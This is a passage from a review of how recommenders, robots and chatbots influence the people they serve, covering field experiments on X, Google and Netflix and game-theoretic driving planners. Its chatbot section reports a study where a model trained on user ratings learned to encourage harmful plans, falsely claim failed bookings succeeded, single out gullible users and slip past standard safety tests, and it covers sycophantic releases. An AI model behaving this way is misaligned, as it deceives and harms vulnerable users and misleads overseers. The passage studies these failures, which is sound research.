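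In the conspiracy example, only inaction passes. Kanwal and Tran object that a system held to this standard would often do nothing in practice, since inaction always passes. The objection is strongest for tutors and therapists, whose purpose is to change people. It is weaker for a video feed. If its designers can't find any improvement that all of a user's possible selves accept, that might be a good reason not to build it.

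### Preferences about one's own preferences

Ashton and Franklin would ask about users' *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. One of the authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that changed this taste would benefit that author, but the methods that penalise any departure from initial tastes would treat the change as harm.

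People also have preferences about how they change. The gardening viewer might be happy to discover true crime through a friend but object to a feed that cultivates the taste to keep her watching. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users how an item is likely to affect them and ask for consent, much as film ratings warn people about what they will see. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user listed as a fan of 1970s musicals could then say whether that reflects her broader tastes or a passing mood.

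Asking for consent requires a forecast of how each recommendation will change the user, and the 2022 method has so far produced such forecasts only for simulated people. Users' answers may also be inconsistent because, as Kanwal and Tran describe, a person's immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values can all conflict at once. They propose that a system should avoid worsening these conflicts, and that the person should still endorse the whole course of events when she looks back on it. Relying on her later endorsement has the same weakness as judging by final preferences, because the system may have shaped the person who looks back. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine this test with their caps on influence and a rule that the system must not make users' factual beliefs less accurate.

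Meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary tastes, but they can change too. A feed could first persuade the viewer that true-crime fans are unusually perceptive, and then get her sincere consent to becoming one. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge this possibility and say nobody knows how easy it would be.

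## What field experiments on feeds and rankings have measured

The evidence that a recommender can benefit from changing people's tastes comes mostly from simulated users. Field experiments change what people see on a real service and record how they respond. Researchers have run them on X, Facebook, Instagram, Google and Netflix. Several found that a different ranking changed what people clicked on or whom they followed, and a few found that it changed their political opinions.

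### A measure of a platform's influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a platform's *performative power* as the amount by which it can change its users' behaviour. An investigator first chooses a group of users, something to measure about each of them, and a set of changes the platform could make. Write z(u) for what user u does now and z_f(u) for what the same user would do if the platform made change f. Then

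P = the largest value, over all changes f, of the average expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

In the feed game, let z be 1 if a viewer stays all evening and 0 if the viewer leaves early. Everyone stays while the company shows long videos, and everyone would leave early if it switched to clips, so its performative power is 1, the highest possible value. Its power would be 0 if the feed's content had no effect on whether viewers left early.

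Performative power limits how much a company can gain by anticipating its users' reactions. Hardt and colleagues prove that the expected loss of a model fitted to existing data is at most 4LP higher than that of the performatively optimal model, where P is performative power and L measures how sharply the loss can change when the data change. If L is 1 and P is 0.01, anticipating users' reactions reduces the loss by at most 0.04. A large P allows a bigger gain, but it doesn't show that the company has tried to obtain it.

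In one model of people who alter their data to get a favourable decision, a platform's power depends on how much better it is than the alternatives, because nobody puts more effort into adapting than the service is worth to them. The platform has the most power when it can set a separate rule for each person. Under some conditions, competition between just two equivalent firms reduces the power of both to zero.

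Outsiders can estimate performative power without knowing what the company wants or how to define its market. They also don't need to test every possible change. Performative power is the largest effect any change could have, so the effect of a single change is a lower bound on it.

### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own in prominent boxes. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes affect clicks.

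The researchers recruited 85 people to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged or rearrange it in one of six ways, for example by swapping two results or hiding the advertisements. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded about 57,000 clicks, of which the researchers could use 45,625. Nearly all were on Google.

The result that Google ranked first normally received 43 percent of clicks. Its share fell to 24 percent when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16 percent when the extension swapped it with the third. If the outcome is whether a user clicks on that result, Google's performative power is therefore at least 0.27.

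Boxes and advertisements increased the effect. On searches that normally produced a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and showing boxes and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66 percent, compared with leaving it in first place on a page without them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these results to estimate Google's influence over a hypothetical shopping site. Suppose 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70 percent of those come while the site is one of the top two results. If a less favourable arrangement reduces those clicks by 53 percent, Google can redirect about 30 percent of the site's traffic.

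The first result received the most clicks on average, even when the extension had put it there. If a company judged its ranking only by clicks, almost any ranking would therefore tend to look right, which makes these rankings close to performatively stable. But Google's original top result received more clicks in first place than other results did when moved there, so the ranking also reflected what people were looking for.

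The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted directly, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The experiment also measured only immediate responses to small changes, and users may respond differently to a lasting decline in quality. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small partly because an earlier Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had to end after a week when users proved sensitive to worse results.

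### Switching X's algorithm on and off

People's clicks can change without any change in what they want. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested for changes in opinion. In 2023, X users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample is the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

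About three-quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, and the rest the chronological one. The study therefore contains two experiments. One compares people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed. The other compares people who switched it off with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

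| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Put policy issues important to Republicans first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The second experiment had three times as many participants, so a small sample does not explain why it found no effect. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events.

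Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly they feel towards their own party than towards the other. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The changes in opinion seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

The researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of the two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20 percent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the other, and liberal posts were about 3 percent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 percent more common, and posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common.

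Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect persists after users switch the algorithm off because of the accounts they follow. The algorithm shows users posts by conservative activists, and some users start following those activists. The chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these users still see the activists' posts if they return to it.

The researchers tested this by looking at the chronological feeds of people in both groups, including those who no longer used that feed. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in this feed was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60 percent. There was no such difference before the experiment. Users also steer their own feeds by choosing which accounts to follow, so the change reflects their choices as well as the algorithm's influence.

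This evidence supports the explanation, but it comes from few people. Only 556 participants who started on the chronological feed provided data on the accounts they followed, and a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people in one group. The experiment also never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same person, which would be the most direct test of persistence.

The two experiments also involved different kinds of people. Users of the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. The results hold when Gauthier and colleagues adjust for such differences, but they acknowledge that they could not measure some others, such as how much people want to control what they see. Some users of the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the experiment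 may not show how a first encounter with the algorithm affects people.

### What other designs can detect

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

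The Facebook result agrees with what happened on X when people switched the algorithm off. An experiment that removes the algorithm can detect a feed's week-to-week effects, but it will miss any earlier influence that persists. It therefore can't rule out that Facebook's algorithm had already affected its users' politics. The X experiment doesn't show that it had, because the platforms, the years and many of the questions were different.

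Experiments in which people stop using a platform remove the posts of accounts they follow as well as the algorithm's influence. One found that leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced polarization. Another found that leaving Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 election lowered Trump's reported net vote, though the effect was not significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Such experiments can reveal effects that persist in people's networks, but they cannot separate the algorithm's influence from that of friends, news and advertisements on the platform.

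Researchers can also leave the algorithm on and change only how much people see of one kind of content. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this on X with a browser extension; *Science* published the study in 2025. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feed for some participants and added such posts for others.

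The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, the first three without any changes. The 1,256 people who completed it rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in polarization in the United States. But the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the reduction in hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

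Three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changed feeds also affected anger and sadness while people were scrolling, but not in the survey the day after the experiment ended. Because that survey came so soon, the study cannot show whether the warmer or colder feelings lasted.

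*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a much longer experiment, which assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election. Each alternative applied to Facebook, Reddit and X at once. On average, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

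Both re-ranking studies show that the order of posts can change how people feel about political opponents, an effect that the comparison of X's own two feeds did not find. But the researchers designed these rankings to have that effect, so the results show what a platform could do but don't measure how much its current ranking contributes to polarization.

Researchers have run experiments on YouTube with automated accounts instead of people. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment of this kind as one of several studies that found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only content that agrees with them. With automated accounts, researchers can see what a recommender offers in response to a given viewing history, without the expense or risk of experimenting on people. But the accounts have no opinions, so researchers can't use them to measure whether the videos would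 have persuaded anyone.

### What personalised recommendations are worth

A ranking that influences people can also help them find what they want. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one, using 35 days of viewing by about two million US users in early 2025. In its model, a form of quantal response, each title has a value for each user that depends on what the user has watched before, and a recommendation adds a bonus to that value. The researchers separated the bonus from users' own tastes by using partly random variation in what Netflix recommends to similar users.

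Engagement here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day. The last column shows the change in a standard index of how concentrated viewing is on a few titles.

| Replacement | Engagement | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler personalised method, typical of 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |

These are predictions, since Netflix did not give any users the simpler recommenders. To check the model, the researchers ran a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more recommendations from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from the others. The model's predictions of which titles would gain and lose viewers correlated with the results at 0.86.

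Zielnicki and colleagues also studied why users who are recommended a title are more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. About 51 percent of the difference arises because the recommender picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway, and another 42 percent because a recommendation affects these people more than others. The effect a recommendation would have on an average user accounts for only 7 percent.

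This suggests that the recommender increases viewing mainly by matching titles to people, which is probably good for viewers. But the 42 percent could also arise because recommendations work best on the people who find them hardest to resist.

The study measures what recommendations are worth to Netflix more directly than what they are worth to viewers. Subscribers pay the same whatever they watch, so the price can't be used to measure how much they value a title. Zielnicki and colleagues expect that a service people keep paying for is generally better for them, but they decline to make precise claims about viewers' welfare. Viewers can watch more and be worse off, as they are under the half-and-half rule in the feed game. All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and had a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor.

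### How a company's own tests can mislead it

Companies usually A/B test a new ranking on a small group of users before releasing it. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, explain why the result can differ from the effect of a full release. During the test, the recommender learns mostly from the behaviour of users who still have the old ranking. Content creators also have little reason to adapt to a ranking that reaches 1 percent of their audience.

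Zheng and Zhao define *algorithm adaptation bias* as the effect measured in a small test minus the effect of a full release. Suppose users watch for 10 minutes a day under the old ranking. A new ranking favours cooking videos, but there are few good ones to show, so the test group also watches for 10 minutes and the measured effect is zero. After a full release, creators make more cooking videos, the recommender learns who likes them, and viewing rises to 12 minutes. The bias is 0 − 2 = −2 minutes.

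They expect the bias to usually favour the existing ranking. The two authors work at Roblox, a games platform, and describe a new thumbnail design that had no significant effect in tests, though an improvement followed each of its two releases. Changes to ranking formulas also seemed to do better after release than in tests. They give no figures, and a comparison over time can pick up other changes on the platform, so these cases illustrate the problem but don't show how large it is.

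A test can also overstate the benefit of a change. A ranking that creators can easily game might do well in a small test but badly once they learn to exploit it. In the feed game, a short trial of clips overstated the company's gain because viewers had not yet changed their habits.

Zheng and Zhao suggest training each version only on data from its own test group, though they warn that this can take too many resources on a large platform. A less demanding precaution is to increase the new version's share of users in steps, for instance to half, and check whether its measured effect grows.

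Academic experiments have a related limitation. The 4,965 participants were a tiny fraction of X's users, so people kept writing posts for an audience that mostly used the algorithm, and the algorithm kept learning from that audience. The study therefore measured the effect of changing one person's feed while everyone else's stayed the same. If X switched off the algorithm for everyone, people might write different posts, and the political effect could be larger or smaller. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes the same problem in estimating performative power: a position effect measured on individual users gives a lower bound on a platform's power only if users do not influence one another.

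### Influence without proof of anticipation

These experiments show that rankings influence people, but not that a platform foresaw this influence or chose its ranking to produce it, as a Stackelberg leader in the full sense would.

Costa writes in *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* that the platform "subtly nudged" its users' positions on political issues. That wording suggests a purpose, but the experiment did not test for one. X's owner may have wanted to make users more conservative, or the ranking may have promoted whatever attracted the most engagement, with the political effect as a by-product. On average, posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. Both facts are consistent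 with the effect being a by-product, but neither rules out that it was intended in 2023.

A ranking that rewards engagement could also promote hostile political posts without anyone at the company having considered their effect on polarization. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts received more engagement than other posts, and that hostile political posts received no more than moderate ones. Such a ranking would therefore promote hostile posts along with other political posts.

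To show that the company anticipated users' responses, we would need to know whether it would have chosen a different ranking if users had responded differently. Its internal forecasts, the measures it used to compare versions, and the length of its tests could help answer this, but outsiders rarely see any of them. Even a complete record might contain no forecast, because long A/B tests can select a leader's rule without one.

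The company's interest in the outcome is easier to identify in the Google Shopping case, because the change sent visitors to Google's own service. But the browser experiment would have measured the same loss of clicks if Google had moved its rivals down by accident.

The Netflix study comes closest to showing that a company can anticipate its users. Its model predicts how viewers would respond to recommenders that Netflix is not using, and a large randomised experiment supports its predictions about smaller changes. However, the study doesn't show that Netflix used these predictions to choose its recommender, and the experiment measured only what people watched over five weeks, not whether their tastes changed permanently.

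## Robots and chatbots that act on predicted human reactions

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company chose its ranking by forecasting how users would respond. They can tell with some robots, because the published control program includes the forecast as a step. Chatbots are harder to classify because nobody writes them a rule for predicting users' reactions, but training on users' approval can make them behave as if they had one.

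### A car that expects other drivers to brake

Suppose an automated car needs to change lanes while another car approaches in the next lane. Waiting for the other car to pass would delay it by three seconds. If it pulls in ahead instead, the other driver must brake to avoid a crash and loses one second. The automated car waits if its program treats the driver as an object moving at constant speed, because the program then predicts a crash, but it pulls in if the program predicts that the driver will react by braking.

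Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner that predicts reactions. It works in three steps:

1. For each sequence of movements the car could make, it predicts the driver's response, assuming that the driver does whatever scores highest on an estimate of the driver's own goals.
2. It adds up the car's reward if both cars move as predicted.
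3. It picks the sequence with the highest total.

The car maximises R(x, u, h*(x, u)), where x is the current position and speed of both cars, u is the car's movements, and h*(x, u) is the driver's predicted best response. This is a Stackelberg leader's calculation. The commitment is physical, because the driver can see a car halfway into the lane and knows it can't instantly move back. To estimate what drivers want, Sadigh and colleagues assumed people choose movements according to the quantal response formula.

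The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. The car pulled in front of people when it predicted they would brake. It blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to make a driver go first. A user study suggested that the planner could change people's driving in the intended ways. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later version of the work, adds that the planner was more efficient than one that treated people as moving obstacles.

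In the lane example, the total delay falls from three seconds to one, but the other driver now bears all of it. If braking delayed the driver by five seconds, the car would still pull in, because its reward depends only on its own delay. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that game-theoretic planners were making cars more aggressive, and adds courtesy to the car's objective. A car that gave the driver's delay the same weight as its own would pull in if braking delayed the driver by one second, but wait if it delayed the driver by five.

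A car can also influence drivers for the benefit of everyone on the road. In *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, Lazar, Pedarsani and colleagues (2018) designed rewards that lead automated cars to guide human drivers into an arrangement of lanes that fits more vehicles. They acknowledge that a car optimising its own reward can implicitly manipulate the driver next to it.

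### Robots that influence a partner in a shared task

When a person and a robot want the same result, the robot can lead by showing the person what it can and can't do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) treats the robot as the leader and the person as a follower whose reward changes as she learns what the robot can do. For example, a robot that can't lift a heavy tray might try once in front of her so that she takes the trays from then on. In an experiment where people and a robot cleared a table together, teams performed significantly better with this model than with policies that assumed people would adapt completely. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes related work in manufacturing and assistive care.

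An agent can learn from data how people react, so programmers don't have to supply a model of the person. Hong, Levine and Dragan, in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained agents on records of two people working together, without any new trials. The method combines pieces of different records. If a cook puts a plate next to a partner in one record, and someone with a plate at hand starts to serve the food in another, the agent can infer that placing a plate there will prompt its partner to serve. It can find such a strategy even if nobody in the data tried to influence anyone.

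In a shared task, the partner benefits too. But the method searches for whatever raises the agent's reward, so it could equally find ways to influence a partner that benefit only the agent.

### Whether influence lasts once people adapt

These planners assume that people will keep reacting the same way. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that a Stackelberg planner loses influence over repeated encounters. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports those results in more detail and adds new experiments.

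In the first experiment, people shared a simulated road with an automated car. The researchers rewarded the car for slowing participants down without a collision, and participants earned points for making progress safely. Forty-five people took part online, where they watched the start of each encounter and chose whether to yield or try to pass. Ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout.

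The online participants passed the car significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The participants who used the driving simulator got significantly further in all three settings. They had practised alone until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so they probably improved by learning about the car rather than by learning to use the simulator.

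This is direct evidence that followers adapt to a leader's strategy. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues show how such adaptation can reverse the order of play. The simulated driver starts to move first and leaves the car to react, but the car still plans as the leader, which causes more collisions.

The researchers then tested robots that make themselves harder to anticipate. Eleven people carried blocks across a room while a drone repeatedly crossed their path. One drone used the Stackelberg planner and always gave way when the person came within a certain distance. The other drone's objective also rewarded keeping the person unsure of its aims. In practice, it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing away. The Stackelberg drone backed away more in later crossings than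 in early ones, but the increase was not statistically significant.

In the last experiment, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the automated car, with 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection for each version. The first used the Stackelberg planner, the second added random noise to its movements, and the third modelled how the driver's strategy would change from one encounter to the next. Only the third version still slowed people down at the end. It also had fewer collisions than the other two at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy version. Participants found it harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

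Sagheb and colleagues describe the aim as making people drive more defensively, which could prevent accidents on a real road. In the experiment, however, participants earned points for progress, so the car that kept its influence also kept them from earning more. This gave them a reason to resist. People who clear a table with a robot have no such reason, so influence that helps them may last longer, but these experiments did not test that.

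The company in the feed game gains because viewers know its rule, but the drone's extra term rewards it for keeping people from working out its rule. A robot like this can be a leader in that it plans around people's reactions, but it makes no commitment they could rely on.

### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A chatbot can learn to influence people without an explicit model of them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained it to give more answers that users liked and fewer that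 they disliked.

| Situation | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to discourage the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
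| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

With the therapy and political users, the model learned only to please, because the users already wanted the answers it gave. With undecided users, it first changed what they did, which earned it better ratings later in the conversation. A Stackelberg leader would choose the same answers for the same reason, although here, as with some recommenders, training produced the behaviour without anyone planning it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setup with undecided users is unrealistic.

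They also doubted that every real user would approve of harmful encouragement, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, only some of whom ("gameable" users) rated such encouragement well. The model saw a short background description of each user, which hinted that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on hints about gullibility, because the model could also use other differences between the descriptions.

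A small minority of gameable users is enough because the model can answer each group differently. Suppose gameable users are 2 percent of the total and give a thumbs-up to encouragement and a thumbs-down to honest advice, while everyone else does the reverse. If the model had to treat everyone alike, it would do best with honest advice, which would please 98 percent of users. If it can recognise the gameable users, it can please everyone by encouraging them and giving the rest honest advice.

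The chatbot doesn't need to recognise gameable users perfectly. Suppose the cues that identify every gameable user also appear in 1 percent of the others. Two-thirds of the users with these cues are then gameable, so encouraging everyone who has them still earns more approval than honest advice. If the cues appear in 5 percent of the others, fewer than a third of the users who have them are gameable, and honest advice earns more. A chatbot that knows more about its users could therefore target smaller groups.

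### Which remedies worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 percent of the data, they did little to reduce harmful encouragement in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those scores could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers then had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. These remarks are harder to recognise as harmful because an honest adviser might make them too.

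Standard tests often failed to detect the problem. After training, the models frequently scored about the same as before on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (excessive agreement or flattery). When only 2 percent of users were gameable, the scores did not change at all, because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour.

Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. The study involved no real users, so it shows what a model can learn from ratings like these but not how often real people give them. Training on longer conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse, but this training was unstable, so the result is weak evidence that long-term planning adds little.

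Ratings from real users also give some cause for concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that conversations with Claude received a higher share of positive ratings than average when they had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where distortion had apparently occurred, ratings were still above average for beliefs, but well below average for value judgements and actions. One possible reason is that people notice a bad decision more easily than a false belief. The data don't show how the same users would have rated a better answer.

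### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The chatbot's memory of a user also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases.

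Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the results of a small A/B test were mostly positive. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "did not fully account for how users' interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time". By this account, it adjusted its model to users' immediate reactions without anticipating how people would respond to months of flattery. A Stackelberg leader would have tried to predict that response even if it did not care about users' welfare, because people who stop trusting a chatbot may stop using it.

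The explanation is OpenAI's own and doesn't show how much each change contributed. It is good evidence that training and testing on approval can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but not that users adapted, because few people can have formed new habits in so short a time. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief release reached a very large audience.

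OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy as part of its release process. It also promised to hold back a model if there are signs of bad behaviour, even when A/B tests look good.

### How agreement changes people's judgement

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how such agreement affects users. They first compared 11 AI models with people who answered the same requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50 percent more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts on which readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of these cases.

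In a live experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

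This experiment compared two chatbots, so part of the difference could arise because the other chatbot persuaded people that they were at fault. It also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The final version, which Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026, includes three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

People who know that a chatbot tends to agree with them could in principle discount its agreement, as users do in the model of a committed adviser. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* with 2,610 people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The table shows each banner's effect in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals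 in brackets.

| Banner | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| It may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| The same, plus a warning about relationships and well-being | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The two banners about agreement made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to return to it. None of the banners had a statistically significant effect on how people judged their own conflict. But a modest benefit remains possible, because Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that effects of at least 0.15 standard deviations would matter, and some of the confidence intervals include effects of that size.

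Unlike shoppers who know an assistant's rule, people who read that a chatbot "may" agree with them don't learn how often it agrees without good reason, or whether it is doing so now.

### Whether users adapt to the chatbot

A single conversation with a chatbot can please people and change their judgement, but it is too short for them to form a habit. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day.

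People with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt slightly more understood as the weeks went on, and the increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. This change must have come from the users, because the chatbots kept no record of earlier conversations and so could not adapt to anyone over time.

People are usually more inclined to seek advice from friends and family than from AI. In the sycophantic group, this gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. The difference appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a quick adjustment than a gradual increase in dependence. People in the sycophantic group were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 points), although they spent no less time with others.

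In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who picked the challenging one more often praised its objectivity. The experiment suggests that competition for users will not by itself eliminate sycophancy, but it shows only that people liked the sycophantic chatbot, not that they had adapted to it.

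Chatbots that remember their users can adapt as well. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes how users and chatbots then adapt to each other. For example, users learn which phrasings get useful answers, while the chatbot learns their preferences. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues studied this at Google DeepMind with 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile from a survey, and a third had no information about the user.

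With all three versions, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, found it more competent and became more receptive to its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends, so people were mainly responding to repeated use. They also disclosed more personal information over time, and the increase was faster with the version that remembered them. The topic changed every day, which could explain some of this increase.

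After the five days, people who had used the chatbot with memory or the one without personal information were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. People whose chatbot had a survey profile showed no such decline with friends and experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on a survey feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a person. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how much of the decline came from using AI.

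A longer trial found less effect from a chatbot's design. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to different conditions for four weeks and found no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this doesn't show which came first, since lonely people may use chatbots more.

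Records of ordinary use suggest that most habits change slowly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. The complexity of a typical user's messages rose by only 6 to 10 percent, and the share of completed tasks by at most 2 percent. People also tried fewer kinds of task over time. Frequent users wrote more complex messages than occasional users, but had done so from the start.

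These records don't contradict the experiments, because they measure what people ask for and how they phrase it, not whether they trust the answers. Averages can also hide users who change in opposite directions. The records do show that a company could easily mistake a change in who its users are for a change in individual users. Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individual users did, mostly because people who joined later had different habits.

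## How to tell leadership that serves users from leadership that exploits them

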